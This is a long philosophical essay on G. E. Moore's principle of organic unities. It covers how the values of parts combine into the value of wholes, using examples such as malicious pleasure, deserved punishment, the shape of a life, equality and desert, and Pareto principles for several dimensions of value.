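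Moore took the word "organic" from followers of Hegel, who used it for several different ideas. One was mutual causal dependence, as when the heart and lungs keep each other alive. Such dependence implies nothing about value, since two things could sustain each other without either being good. An organic unity in Moore's sense doesn't require it either. The parts of a picture do not keep one another in existence, yet the picture may be worthless if one of them is missing.

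Hegelians also held that a part has no meaning apart from its whole, so that a severed arm is no longer really an arm. Moore thought this view contradicted itself, because we can call an arm part of a body only if we can think of the arm as distinct from the body. On his view, a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, and any extra value belongs to the whole. He compared the opposite view to arguing that, because two stones are two, each stone must be two.

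According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), idealists such as F. H. Bradley had already accepted the principle, but they believed that parts lose their separate values in the whole, so nobody could calculate one value from the others. Moore kept the values of the parts fixed, which made such calculations possible.

### Value "as a whole" and value "on the whole"

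Moore distinguishes two quantities with confusingly similar names. The value of something "as a whole" is the extra value that arises solely from the combination of its parts. Its value "on the whole" is that extra amount plus the values of the parts. If two parts have values a and b by themselves, and their combination has value c as a whole, then

value on the whole = a + b + c.

Suppose a beautiful vase that nobody sees is worth 1, bare consciousness is worth 1, and consciousness of the vase's beauty is worth 20. The parts add up to 2, so the remaining 18 is the value as a whole.

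The formula defines c as whatever remains when we subtract the value of the parts from the value of the whole, so it can't show that there are organic unities. Additivity is the claim that c is always zero. Moore held that it sometimes isn't, and we can only tell whether he was right by looking at particular cases. The value of c can also be negative, as some think it is when a person takes pleasure in another's pain.

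Moore used the distinction to describe artistic styles. He thought classical artists try to get as much value as possible from the combination of parts, while romantic artists sacrifice some of that value to make one part magnificent. Both methods can produce equally good results on the whole.

### Admiring beauty

According to the argument for the vase example, a beautiful object is worth little if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness can't be worth much by itself either, because many conscious states have almost no value. Someone staring at a blank wall is conscious, for example, and since the wall is neutral, it can't be cancelling out some great value in the consciousness. So the great value of being conscious of something beautiful can't come from either part alone, or from adding the values of the two together.

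In *The Ideal*, Moore divides appreciation further into awareness of an object's beautiful qualities and an appropriate emotion towards them. He doubts that the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth much if the person feeling it had no awareness of the notes. Hearing every note with the right emotion would not be enough either if the person missed the melody and harmony. If someone felt the same emotion towards something ugly, the result could be positively bad.

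Moore defined beauty as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. This definition guarantees that admiring beauty is good, but not that admiring beauty is better than its parts added together. This answers the objection that his example is true by definition, which is similar to a complaint the encyclopedia makes.

A more serious challenge comes from Ross's account of art, on which enjoying a painting is just pleasure plus insight. If both are substantial goods, Moore's gap between 2 and 20 may come from dividing the experience into the wrong parts. One test is to compare two gallery visitors who have equal insight into the same painting and equal pleasure, but one enjoys the painting while the other enjoys a piece of chocolate. The first visitor's experience seems better, which suggests that it matters whether people take pleasure in what they understand. But the difference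 seems much smaller than the one Moore had in mind.

Some recent theories of welfare depend on the same idea. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, discusses theories by Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan on which a person's good is a whole that combines pleasure with something like knowledge, rather than either one alone. Such a theory can explain why a life of trivial pleasures and a life of joyless discovery both seem to lack something.

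### What follows from removing a part

Consciousness of the vase has a value of 20, while the vase alone and bare consciousness each have a value of 1. The other 18 units come from the combination, so removing either part lowers the value by 19. If we credited each part with that full loss, we would count the 18 units twice and give the parts a total value of 38, nearly twice that of the whole.

Moore used this point against Sidgwick's case for hedonism. Sidgwick held that a world without pleasure would have no value, and concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. In *Principia Ethica* Moore rejected the premise, because he thought a beautiful world would be good even with no minds in it. He also argued that the conclusion would not follow from the premise. Even if nothing is good unless it includes some pleasure, adding love or knowledge to a whole that contains pleasure still makes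 that whole better. In the comparison between the knowing and the ignorant people, pleasure was worth 10 in both outcomes. Even if knowledge is worth nothing by itself, the first outcome may still be better, with a value of 10 + 0 + 5.

People make a related mistake when they notice that all good things share a feature and conclude that only this feature makes them good. Moore replied that we should consider the feature by itself. An enjoyment can be much better or much worse than the pleasure in it would be by itself, so its value does not come only from the pleasure.

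This refutes Sidgwick's argument but not hedonism, since pleasure might still be the only good. Moore was less convincing when he denied that knowledge has much value of its own. He thought people mistake knowledge for a good in itself because it is necessary for some great goods, such as the appreciation of real beauty. In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka objects that many people think it better to know even ugly facts, such as that a friend has deceived them.

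### Crime and punishment

Moore's punishment example combines two bad things, a person's wickedness and the pain that person suffers for it. Moore thought that the pain is still bad when the person deserves it, but that the two together may be less bad than the wickedness alone. With invented numbers again, if the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain −4, the parts add up to −14. If their combination adds +6, which is its value as a whole, then the value on the whole is −8, which is better than the −10 of unpunished wickedness.

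If Moore is right, adding something bad can improve an outcome even when it has no good effects, such as deterring other people. He recognised that this has limits. If the pain were severe enough to be worth −9, the total would be −13, and it would be better not to punish. He also saw no reason to think that the whole is ever good, rather than less bad. *Principia Ethica* therefore doesn't support the view that punishing the guilty is intrinsically good, and *Retribution and organic unities* (2006) says that Moore's principle excludes it. Hurka agrees with Moore that deserved pain remains bad, because the best response to it mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with regret at the suffering.

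Anyone who thinks only good effects can justify punishment will reject the +6. Sven Danielsson devised a version of the case that avoids this disagreement. In one outcome, Alf commits a crime and is punished. In the other, Beth commits an equally bad crime and Alf receives the same punishment. Each outcome contains one crime and one punishment, but the second seems worse, even to people who think punishment never makes anything better in itself. A defender of additivity might say the second outcome contains a further bad thing, the injustice to Alf. But the injustice is that the wrong person is punished, which looks more like a fact about how the parts fit together than like another part.

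If bad things can improve the wholes they belong to, this may also help with the problem of evil, as Chisholm proposed. An all-powerful God, who could produce any good effect directly, would never need a bad thing as a means. But even God could not create a whole without one of its essential parts. Moore's example of compassion shows that the argument is incomplete. He thought compassion was admirable, and it involves awareness of someone's pain. But a reader can feel compassion for a fictional character, so the value of compassion does not by itself give anyone a reason to want real pain.

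### Variety and improvement

In *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Brentano accepted a "principle of summation" that rules out organic unities. But elsewhere, as Chisholm explained in a 1986 book, he held that a change from bad to good is better than the same change in reverse, even if the good and bad things in each add up to the same amount.

Chisholm also thought that variety is good, and gave the example of two identical beautiful paintings and a piece of music. Suppose that contemplating either painting is slightly better than listening to the music. It still seems better to contemplate one painting and listen to the music than to contemplate both paintings. But if contemplating each painting is worth 10 and listening to the music is worth 9, the two paintings add up to 20, and one painting with the music adds up to only 19. If we simply add fixed values, any numbers that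 rank a painting above the music will favor the two paintings, because adding the same amount to both sides doesn't change which is greater.

A common reply is that variety is only instrumentally good, because the second painting adds less value than the first. Heathwood mentions a similar reply about improvement, that a life that gets better may have other advantages, and cites Fred Feldman's discussion of both. To set boredom aside, suppose you forget the first painting before you see the second and enjoy the second just as much. The preference for the music then seems weaker, though it may not disappear.

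### The shape of a life

J. David Velleman's essay *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares a life that improves, from a deprived childhood and troubled youth to success and a peaceful retirement, with one that declines, from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disasters and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman still expects most people to think that the improving life is better for the person who lives it. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this the shape of a life hypothesis. Roughly, lives are better when momentary well-being rises over time.

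Velleman also argues that if a life's value were the sum of the values of its moments, a bad childhood would permanently limit how good the life could be. He finds this implausible, because we don't read the opening chapters of a biography as setting such a limit. This argument is less convincing, since it isn't strange to think that someone with a wretched childhood has lost something that no later success can restore, or that the same success after a happy childhood would have made a better life.

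The slope may not be what matters. Michael Slote thought that good things count for more when they come late in life, and compared a politician who succeeds after years of failure with one who succeeds young and then permanently loses power. Velleman doubts that timing explains our preference for the first career. A politician who knew only that he would have ten good years, in either his thirties or his fifties, would probably not care which. He would care if he learned that the later success would reward a long struggle and the earlier one would come before a collapse. He would also care whether the struggle ended with an election victory or a lottery win, even if he would be just as happy afterwards either way.

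Velleman's example of two marriages is more persuasive because the two lives don't differ in timing or slope. Both contain ten unhappy years of marriage followed by a long period of happiness. In one you divorce and remarry, while in the other the marriage recovers and you come to see the difficult years as the foundation of your happiness. You are equally well off at each moment in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second is better because the later years redeem the earlier ones instead of just making up for them.

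Velleman thinks it better if your efforts to save the marriage succeed, even if during the unhappy years you wished just as strongly to start again with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, so a desire theorist can't explain why the second life is better by saying that you eventually get what you wanted.

If Velleman is right, how good a life was depends on more than how well off the person was at each moment. But it is hard to imagine the moments as equally good in both lives, because a person who regards a decade as a dead loss will usually feel worse about it than someone who sees it as the start of something good. The example is also about welfare, so it bears on the goodness of outcomes only if an outcome is better, other things being equal, when people's lives as a whole go better for them.

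### Equality and desert

Some patterns concern the mixture of goods within one life, as in Ruth Chang's example of an unbalanced life, while others involve more than one person. Suppose two people each have 50 units of welfare in one outcome, while in a second outcome one has 90 and the other has 10. Both outcomes total 100. People who value equality for its own sake will prefer the first, and can express this by giving the second a value as a whole of −20, which makes it worth 80 instead of 100. The inequality is a relation between the two people, so neither person's life contains it.

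Prioritarians can explain this preference differently. They hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose each person's first 50 units count in full and any further units count half. The equal outcome is then worth 50 + 50 = 100, and the unequal one is worth 70 + 10 = 80. These are the same values as before, but we reached them by adding up what each life contributes separately, without giving any value to the pattern.

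The two explanations give different verdicts if we reduce the better-off person from 90 to 10 without helping the other. Someone who values equality for its own sake must say that this outcome is better in one respect, even if it is much worse overall. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. A prioritarian sees no improvement in any respect, which seems more plausible. Equality is therefore a weaker example of an organic unity than it first appears.

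Prioritarianism can't explain judgments about desert in the same way. Suppose a virtuous person has 90 units of welfare and a vicious person has 10 in one outcome, and the reverse is true in another. Both outcomes have the same total welfare, degree of inequality and priority-weighted sum. If the first is better, as in Ross's pair of universes, this must be because each person's welfare matches their character. People who think nobody deserves to be worse off than anyone else will deny that the first is better, but for everyone else desert is a clearer case than equality of a pattern that matters.

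### Ranking outcomes with the same contents

The two outcomes in the desert example contain the same amounts of virtue, vice and welfare. Any method that looks only at these amounts therefore ranks the outcomes equally, however it weighs the amounts and whether it adds them or combines them in some other way. If one outcome is better, a correct ranking must also consider who has which goods and, in other cases, in what order the goods come and how they are connected.

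Moore concluded from his principle that the best outcome might not contain every kind of good, because leaving one out could improve the whole. But he thought most philosophical descriptions of heaven leave out great goods without any apparent gain. In his view, philosophers had usually looked for the best single thing and forgotten that a great good and a lesser one together can be better than either alone.

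A defender of simple lists could add the arrangement as another good, and Ross did something like this when he listed happiness in proportion to virtue as a separate good. But Ross also denied that the presence of a whole's elements together is itself another element, in a passage quoted in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015). Zimmerman agrees that a relation can't be part of an object such as a ball, but suggests that a particular instance of a relation might be part of a state. Even if he is right, we can't value each item on the longer list separately, because judging how good it is for happiness to match virtue requires considering both together.

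## Do wholes add value, do parts change value, or neither

John hears that Mary is in pain, and the news pleases him. Most people think his pleasure is bad and that it would have been better if he had felt nothing. But pleasure is usually good, so we need to explain why John's pleasure does not improve the outcome.

Adding up the values of the parts gives the wrong answer. If Mary's pain is worth −10 and John's pleasure at it is worth 4, the total is −6, which is better than −10. As Heathwood points out, this would mean that someone else's enjoyment of a person's suffering makes things better.

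Chisholm and Noah Lemos both noticed that John's reaction to Mary's pain is just as malicious if he is mistaken and she is not in pain. So we can set aside the value of her pain and consider only his being pleased at it. Suppose this is worth −5, while the same amount of pleasure in something innocent would be worth 4.

Hedonists who count every pleasure as good will reject the −5. Fletcher, in an article on hedonism and malicious pleasure, argues that our intuitions about such cases may mislead us. They might if, for example, we can't help thinking about what people like John will probably do next. But John's pleasure still seems bad if he is bedridden and never tells anyone, so this can't be the whole explanation. Those who accept the −5 disagree about where it comes from.

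### Moore: the pleasure stays good

Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature. He thought John's pleasure could be exactly like a pleasure in Mary's recovery, and if it is, both must have the same value, 4. The badness then comes from the combination, which has a value as a whole of −9. Adding the two gives a value on the whole of 4 − 9 = −5. The 4 is higher than Moore would have allowed, since according to *Moore in the Middle* he gave pleasure minimal value at most, though he considered pain a serious evil.

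This differs from ordinary outweighing. If a good meal gives someone a bad stomach ache, the pain may outweigh the pleasure, and we can point to both. John's malicious pleasure has no obvious bad part that outweighs the good one. Chisholm said that in such cases the whole "defeats" the value of the part, and Zimmerman adds that defeat comes in degrees. If John's being pleased at Mary's pain were worth 1, the whole would only reduce the goodness of the pleasure, and if it were worth 0, the whole would cancel that goodness. At −5, the whole turns something good into something bad.

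Critics find this hard to believe because it seems to require mixed feelings. If the pleasure is still worth 4, someone who learns what John is feeling should regret it overall but be glad of the pleasure in it. It is not clear that the pleasure is anything to be glad about.

Lemos defends Moore with a case in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. An onlooker is displeased simply that John is pleased, not that he is pleased at her pain. This seems a bad attitude to have, and Lemos thinks the best explanation is that John's being pleased is still good. Another explanation is that most pleasures are harmless, so someone who resents a pleasure without considering its object is usually being mean. That would make the onlooker's attitude objectionable even if John's pleasure were not good.

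### Conditional value: the pleasure turns bad

Kant held that happiness is good only when the happy person has a good will. Korsgaard has defended a view of this kind, on which the value of some things depends on conditions outside them. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. On a conditional view, John's pleasure is itself worth −5 when he takes it in Mary's pain, though it would be worth 4 in another setting, so the combination adds no further value.

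Conditional views can disagree about what the condition is. Kant's condition concerns the person's character, so even a wicked person's enjoyment of a sunset does not count as good. If the condition instead concerns the object of the pleasure, that enjoyment can be as good as anyone else's. The choice affects how we rank outcomes, and the idea of conditional value does not determine which condition is correct.

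The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another question for this view. Suppose Mary really is in pain, which has a value of −10, and her pain and John's pleasure in it have a total value of −15. We could reach this total by giving the pleasure a value of −5, but we could equally keep the pleasure at 4 and say that Mary's pain has worsened to −19 because someone is enjoying it. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the extra badness to the pleasure and the pain together.

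John's pleasure would be just as malicious if Mary were well and had no pain that could become worse. So the badness must lie in his pleasure.

In other cases, it is harder to tell which part changes value. In Chisholm's example, a painting and a piece of music are better together than two identical paintings, although either painting is slightly better than the music. The music may gain value from being heard alongside the painting, the painting may gain value from the music, or the second painting may lose value by repeating the first. Any of these changes would give the right total, and the example gives no reason to prefer one. Lemos considers this a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to explain the value of the whole by changes in the value of its parts.

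### Two readings with the same totals

Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, showed that Moore's reading and the conditional reading can always agree about overall value. If a Moorean values a whole at a + b + c, a conditionalist can reach the same total by giving the first part the value a + c in that setting. Conversely, a Moorean can take any change in the value of a part and assign it to the combination instead. So if two people agree about how good every outcome is, we can't tell from their ranking of outcomes which reading is correct.

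The names can mislead here. Hurka calls Moore's reading "holistic", whereas Dancy uses "holism" for the view that parts change their value.

Hurka thinks the two readings still differ in how well they express particular evaluative views. One way to choose between them is to ask what attitude we should have towards the part. Moore's reading fits deserved pain if Hurka is right that we should regret the pain even while being satisfied that justice is done. The conditional reading fits malicious pleasure, because we have no reason to welcome John's pleasure.

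Beauty is a more disputed case. Hurka prefers to say that a beautiful object becomes good when someone admires it, since admiring something with no goodness of its own would seem to be a kind of mistake. Lemos replies that we can admire a skilful tennis shot or a well-tailored suit without thinking that either is intrinsically good. That seems right, so Moore can still say that the admiration makes the whole good without changing the object's own value.

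### Additivism, invariabilism and atomism

Campbell Brown's *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) presents the disagreement as a choice between two assumptions. Additivism is the claim that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Invariabilism is the claim that a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context. Together they imply atomism, the view that a thing makes the same difference to the value of every whole it belongs to.

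If John's pleasure is worth 4 in every context (invariabilism) and values add up (additivism), then his pleasure improves things by 4 whether he takes it in Mary's recovery or in her pain. Brown calls atomism absurd and concludes that one of the two assumptions must be false. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism.

Brown sides with Moore, partly because conditional values seem redundant. We need to know how good or bad it is that John is pleased at Mary's pain. Once we know that this is worth −5, it is not obvious what we gain by giving the pleasure a second value as part of that whole.

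Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies that Moore's view is no simpler. In Fletcher's example, a man enjoys believing that someone admires him, and the other person may admire him, loathe him or not care. The pleasure is worth 5 by itself. A Moorean might value the whole at 20 if the admiration is real, 3 if the other person is indifferent and −10 if they loathe him. Fletcher considers the two views equally simple, because the conditionalist gives one pleasure a different value in each situation while the Moorean needs a different whole for each.

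Fletcher also thinks the Moorean may be changing the subject. When we learn that a punished person was innocent, we seem to revise our opinion of the punishment itself. On Moore's view, the punishment keeps its value and we have changed our minds only about a larger whole. This is a fair point about how we talk, though people may not distinguish carefully between a punishment and the punishing of an innocent person.

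The two views are less evenly matched in simplicity than Fletcher suggests, because Dancy rejects additivism as well as invariabilism. Dancy distinguishes the value a part has from the value it contributes, and allows a part to contribute less than it has. We then can't work out the value of a whole from the values its parts have within it, so we also need the values they contribute. Brown's complaint about redundancy applies better to this view than to one on which the parts' changed values add up to the value of the whole. Fletcher sets additivism aside to consider invariabilism by itself.

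### Values and reasons

Dancy and Brown both appeal to a necessary connection between values and reasons, but they draw opposite conclusions. Dancy thinks the connection favours the view that values change with context. If John's pleasure were still worth 4, we would expect some reason to protect it, and there seems to be none. If it is worth −5, we can understand why we have reason to wish it would stop.

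Moore's vase example raises the same problem in reverse. The vase is worth only 1, but we may have a strong reason to preserve it for people who will admire it. If reasons follow values, the vase should be worth more when it has admirers. This may be why Dancy never allows a part to contribute more value than it has.

Brown argues that invariabilism preserves the connection between value and reasons, a connection Dancy also accepts. A Moorean can say that our reasons depend on what we can choose. We can't choose the pleasure without its object, so the relevant choice is between John's being pleased at Mary's pain and his feeling nothing. The first is worth −5 and the second 0, so we have a reason to prefer the second. Similarly, our reason to preserve the vase comes from the value of people's admiring it.

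The connection with reasons does not seem able to decide the matter. Suppose we could tell John a joke that he would enjoy and that would make him forget about Mary. This would improve things from −5 to 4. Moore can say that we have kept something good and removed it from a bad combination, while Dancy can say that we have given the pleasure a better context. On both views, we should tell the joke. The connection would favour one view only if some of our reasons to protect or oppose the part did not depend on any difference between the wholes.

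### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

Conditional views are easier to accept if other things are valuable for their own sake because of their relations to something else. Kagan thought this was true of Lincoln's pen, and suggested that destroying it would make the world worse even though it is no longer useful. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen gave the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which someone who idolises her may value for its own sake and not just as a way of feeling connected to her.

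Korsgaard gives the example of a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a warmer plastic parka, so they do not value it only as a means. But nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

Tucker (2017) argues in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* that none of these things can have final value, even on the definitions that supporters of the examples use. On one of those definitions, a thing's final value does not come from the value of anything else. Kagan says that the pen's final value comes from its past usefulness as an instrument. But the pen was valuable as an instrument only because what it helped to bring about was valuable, so its value does not meet the definition.

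Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the dress is valuable just because Diana owned it. Tucker doubts this, because the dress would not have the same value if she had been a villain, so its value seems to depend on the value of her life and actions. Supporters of the examples also use two other definitions, which Tucker argues exclude the examples in much the same way. One requires that the thing itself merit our concern, and not just because something else does. The other requires that it contribute directly to the value of the world. He concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value.

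One could reply that a thing lacks final value only if it gets its value entirely from the value of something else. The pen also gets its value from its history, so it might pass this weaker test. Tucker objects that a knife would pass too, because its value as an instrument depends partly on its shape.

But Tucker's argument may exclude too much. John's pleasure seems bad at least partly because pain is bad. If this means the pleasure owes its badness to the badness of something else, then it is not bad for its own sake either. Tucker could answer that the pleasure is bad because it is a pleasure in pain, without mentioning the badness of pain. But then Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen could answer that the dress is valuable because it belonged to someone who lived as Diana did, without mentioning the value of her life.

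The examples also depend on what sort of thing has value. If only states of affairs do, then the survival of the pen that Lincoln used is valuable, rather than the pen itself. The connection with Lincoln is then part of the valuable state, so that state's value need not depend on anything outside it. We can redescribe John's pleasure in the same way.

### Denial: nothing good was there to begin with

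Moore and the conditionalist both assume that John could have felt the same pleasure about a different object. In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka argues that this misunderstands attitudes. Moore divided an attitude into awareness of an object and an emotion towards it, but Hurka thinks an attitude is a single thing whose object makes it the specific emotion it is. On this view, pleasure at Mary's pain is a different pleasure from pleasure at her recovery, and the first can be intrinsically bad even if Moore is right that intrinsic value never changes.

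It matters what a pleasure is taken in, as Hurka shows with the case of someone who reads a poem while enjoying only a piece of chocolate. Similarly, if John enjoys some chocolate while hearing about Mary's pain, he is aware of her pain and feels pleasure, but he is not being malicious, because malice requires that he be pleased at her pain.

Hurka also describes principles, found in Moore and several of his contemporaries, that give values to whole attitudes. It is good to be pleased at something good or pained at something bad, and bad to be pleased at something bad or pained at something good. The same principles can apply to attitudes towards these attitudes. If John's pleasure in Mary's pain is bad, a third person's pleasure at John's pleasure is also bad.

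Zimmerman develops the denial further. When John is pleased at Mary's pain, he is also pleased, and Zimmerman counts this as a part of the more specific state. The less specific state can't occur on its own, since John has to be pleased in some particular way. Brown (2020) similarly points out in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.

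According to Zimmerman, the bare state of John's being pleased is "evaluatively inadequate", meaning it has no final value at all. This is different from having a value of zero, which would mean we should be indifferent to it for its own sake. If all we know is that John is pleased, Zimmerman thinks we should withhold judgment, because the pleasure might be innocent or malicious. On his view, the value of −5 belongs to John's being pleased at Mary's pain, and this whole contains no good part whose value could be defeated.

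We also have to avoid counting the −5 more than once. If John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down and smoking a cigar, then his being pleased at her pain, his being pleased at it while sitting, and his being pleased at it while sitting and smoking are each worth −5, and each state contains the one before it. Zimmerman therefore adds up only basic values. A state has basic value when it has value but none of its parts does. Being pleased at Mary's pain while smoking a cigar lacks basic value because one of its parts, being pleased at Mary's pain, already has value.

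Lemos objects that Zimmerman has not considered the bare state by itself. To decide that it has no value, Zimmerman thinks about the different pleasures it might belong to, which the isolation test rules out. Zimmerman replies that we must distinguish being pleased from being merely pleased, that is, pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. A mere pleasure might well be good, but John's pleasure does not contain one, because it is inappropriate.

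Another objection is that we should surely prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, even if we know nothing else about either, and this is hard to explain if neither state has any value. Zimmerman replies that on a simple hedonist theory the more specific states behind them do have value, and that our preference between the bare states is for the sake of the specific ones. Lemos maintains that we should prefer John's being pleased for its own sake.

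Zimmerman's answer is more convincing once we give up simple hedonism. Jane may be pained by compassion, and John may be taking pleasure in gloating. If so, it is far from clear that John's state is better. If we prefer the pleasure before we learn these details, that may only be because most pleasures are better than most pains. Brown explains such preferences similarly. You may want it to be true that you are either very happy or moderately happy, without knowing which, because both are better than being neither.

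Evaluative inadequacy is too flexible an idea, though, to show that there are no organic unities. Zimmerman says it fits any theory of value, from one on which every state has value to one on which only the whole world does. We could explain away any supposed organic unity by denying that its parts have value, but the denial is persuasive only when we have independent reason to doubt that a part was good or bad, as we do with John's pleasure.

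### From malicious pleasure to compassion

Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain. Her compassion seems admirable, but it hurts, and we can reasonably wish it didn't. A mixed response seems right here, so we can't say the pain in Jane's compassion has no value of its own.

Zimmerman once treated compassion in the same way as malicious pleasure, but now thinks this was a mistake. He accepts for the sake of argument that Jane's pain is bad and that her compassion as a whole is good, though he does not believe the latter. If the pain is worth −4 and the compassion is worth 2, something has to account for the difference of 6. Zimmerman suggests that it comes from another part of the compassion, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion. The values of the parts would then add up to the value of the whole, and compassion would not be an organic unity.

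He admits that he has no argument for this and says only that he knows of no good reason to deny it. But his own view of malicious pleasure suggests a reason. An appropriate emotion may be delight at a friend's success or grief at a death, and it may be mild or overwhelming. If being pleased is too unspecific to have a value, then experiencing an appropriate emotion seems too unspecific too. If we make it specific enough to be worth 6, by saying which emotion it is and what it is about, we seem to be describing the whole of Jane's compassion again.

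Hurka's account of attitudes deals with this better. Jane's compassion is a single state that is bad because it is painful and good because it is a fitting response to Mary's pain. We can add the values of these two features, −4 and 6, without supposing that each belongs to a separate part.

Hurka also agrees with Moore that compassion is never good enough to make up for the pain it responds to. If Mary's pain is worth −10, Jane's compassion must be worth less than 10, so the two together are still bad. Otherwise it would be better for someone to suffer, so long as someone else felt compassion.

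Some organic unities remain even if we treat attitudes as single things. Hurka discusses Parfit's example of a man who devotes his life to preserving Venice. Suppose his efforts help to save the city in one outcome, while in another he works just as hard but something else saves it. His attitude is the same and Venice survives in both outcomes, but many people think the first is better. A finer description of what he felt can't explain this, because the outcomes differ in how his efforts are connected to the result. Zimmerman could say that the valuable state is his successfully saving Venice. But a failed effort to save Venice also seems to have some value, so this example is more like compassion than malicious pleasure.

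### Can we still add and measure?

If values add up like lengths, replacing one part of a whole with a better part must improve the whole. Measurement theorists call this condition monotonicity. John's case seems to violate it. His being pleased is better than his feeling nothing, but when either is combined with Mary's pain, the whole in which he feels nothing is better. No fixed numbers can represent this by addition, since adding −10 for Mary's pain to both values can't reverse their order.

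On the conditional view, John's pleasure is already worse than feeling nothing when he takes it in Mary's pain, so the order never reverses within that situation. We might then keep additive measurement by requiring monotonicity only within each situation, but Erik Carlson concluded that this probably doesn't work.

Carlson tests this on Danielsson's case, in which Alf's crime followed by Alf's punishment is less bad than Beth's equally bad crime followed by Alf's punishment. To preserve monotonicity, we have to say that Alf's punishment makes his crime less bad than Beth's. It is more plausible that the crimes remain equally bad and that the punishment is less bad when it falls on the offender, but then monotonicity fails.

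Conditionalism also has a problem with situations in which nobody is punished. The two crimes are then equally bad, but punishing Alf for his own crime would still be less bad than punishing him for Beth's. A conditionalist could avoid this by saying that only things that actually happen have value. But then we could not say that it is better for someone to be happy at a given time than unhappy, because the two never happen together. If we allow comparisons between different situations, the original problem returns.

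If only what happens has value, there are also too few combinations for adding values to mean much. Suppose there are three things, A, B and C, and only B and C occur together. If B and C together are better than A, A is better than B, and B is better than C, the numbers 10, 5, 2 and 1 represent this order correctly. But the values of B and C, 2 and 1, do not add up to 10, and nothing in the order requires the value of the combination to be their sum.

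Even if we can assign numbers, they may not be precise. Lemos points out that John may have only a vague idea of how much pain Mary is in, so the badness of his pleasure in it may be vague too. Zimmerman suggests using ranges, so that if one part is worth between −6 and −4 and another between 2 and 3, the whole is worth between −4 and −1. Lemos doubts that we could choose the ranges accurately. If the values cannot be added even in principle, Zimmerman would fall back on the weaker claim that the value of a whole is proportionate to the basic values of its parts.

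In his 2020 paper, Brown argues that for many wholes it does not matter whether values add up. The wholes and parts in his argument are propositions, and a less specific proposition counts as part of a more specific one. Suppose John can be pleased at Mary's pain, which is worth −5, pleased at something innocent, which is worth 4, or not pleased at all, which is worth 0. Brown shows how to find values for the parts that add up to these totals. Here they are 4.5 for "John is not pleased at Mary's pain", −4.5 for "John is not innocently pleased" and −0.5 for "John is pleased". If John is pleased but not innocently pleased, he is pleased at Mary's pain, and the total is −0.5 − 4.5 = −5. The parts also add up to the correct totals in the other two cases.

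We got the value of −0.5 for John's being pleased by working backwards from the totals, and nobody would have thought of it by considering his being pleased on its own. Brown accepts that this does not explain the values of the wholes, and thinks it would be implausible to claim that it did. He argues that additivity, understood only as a claim about whether the numbers add up, does not rule out any ranking of the wholes. He also thinks that only the values of the wholes matter in practice, since John can't be pleased without being pleased in some particular way.

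Brown's argument does not apply when the parts could exist separately. Half of a painting could hang on a wall by itself, and if additivity is true, the value it would have there limits what the whole painting can be worth. If two halves are dull alone but striking together, additivity gives the wrong result. People's lives seem to be separable too. Either of two people could have lived without the other, so we can ask how good each life would be by itself and whether an outcome containing both is worth the sum.

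## How several goods combine into one ranking

If one outcome contains more pleasure than another and just as much of every other good, most people would call it better. They are inferring an overall ranking from a comparison of each good, and some philosophers who believe in several basic goods reject that inference.

The debate usually concerns dimensions of value, the distinct respects in which things can be better or worse. Pleasure and knowledge may be two of them. Two principles, both adapted from the economic theory of collective choice, connect the dimensions with overall value:

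- **Weak Pareto:** if A is better than B on every dimension, A is better overall.
- **Strong Pareto:** if A is better than B on at least one dimension and at least as good on all the others, A is better overall.

Strong Pareto implies Weak Pareto. Neither applies when one outcome is better than another on one dimension and worse on a different one, so even someone like Ross, who doubted that any principle could settle moral conflicts, can accept both. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, consider the two principles the minimum a systematic pluralist must accept.

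### Too much of a good thing

Ruth Chang has offered several counterexamples to Strong Pareto. In one, two lives differ only in that the second contains more pleasure. Chang thinks the second may be worse, because too much pleasure can unbalance a life, and a good life may be an organic unity. Similarly, a murder-mystery epilogue might give *Pride and Prejudice* more literary merit in one respect and still spoil the novel.

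Hedden and Muñoz reply that if imbalance makes a life worse, then balance is itself a dimension on which lives can be better or worse, and it should get its own score. Suppose we score the two lives only on pleasure and meaning, and the first gets (50, 50) while the second gets (100, 50). Strong Pareto then implies that the second is better. Hedden and Muñoz add a score for balance, set at minus twice the gap between the other two scores. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second is now worse on one dimension, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better.

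The three scores add up to 100 for the first life and 50 for the second. If we had set balance at minus half the gap, the totals would be 100 and 125, and the second life would rank higher. Counting balance as a dimension therefore does not settle whether the extra pleasure is worth the loss of balance.

Some people will deny that balance is a dimension, because if it were, we could make the second life better in one respect just by taking pleasure away. This argument resembles the levelling-down objection to equality. Chang can't use the argument, since she thinks taking the pleasure away may improve the life overall. For those who accept it, Hedden and Muñoz have another reply, which is that the unbalanced life isn't worse. It is much better in one respect and no worse in any other, so it is hard to see what could make it worse overall.

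This second reply is convincing if we keep strictly to the example. When we picture a life with too much pleasure, we tend to picture someone who neglects their friends or work, and the meaning in that life would have fallen below 50.

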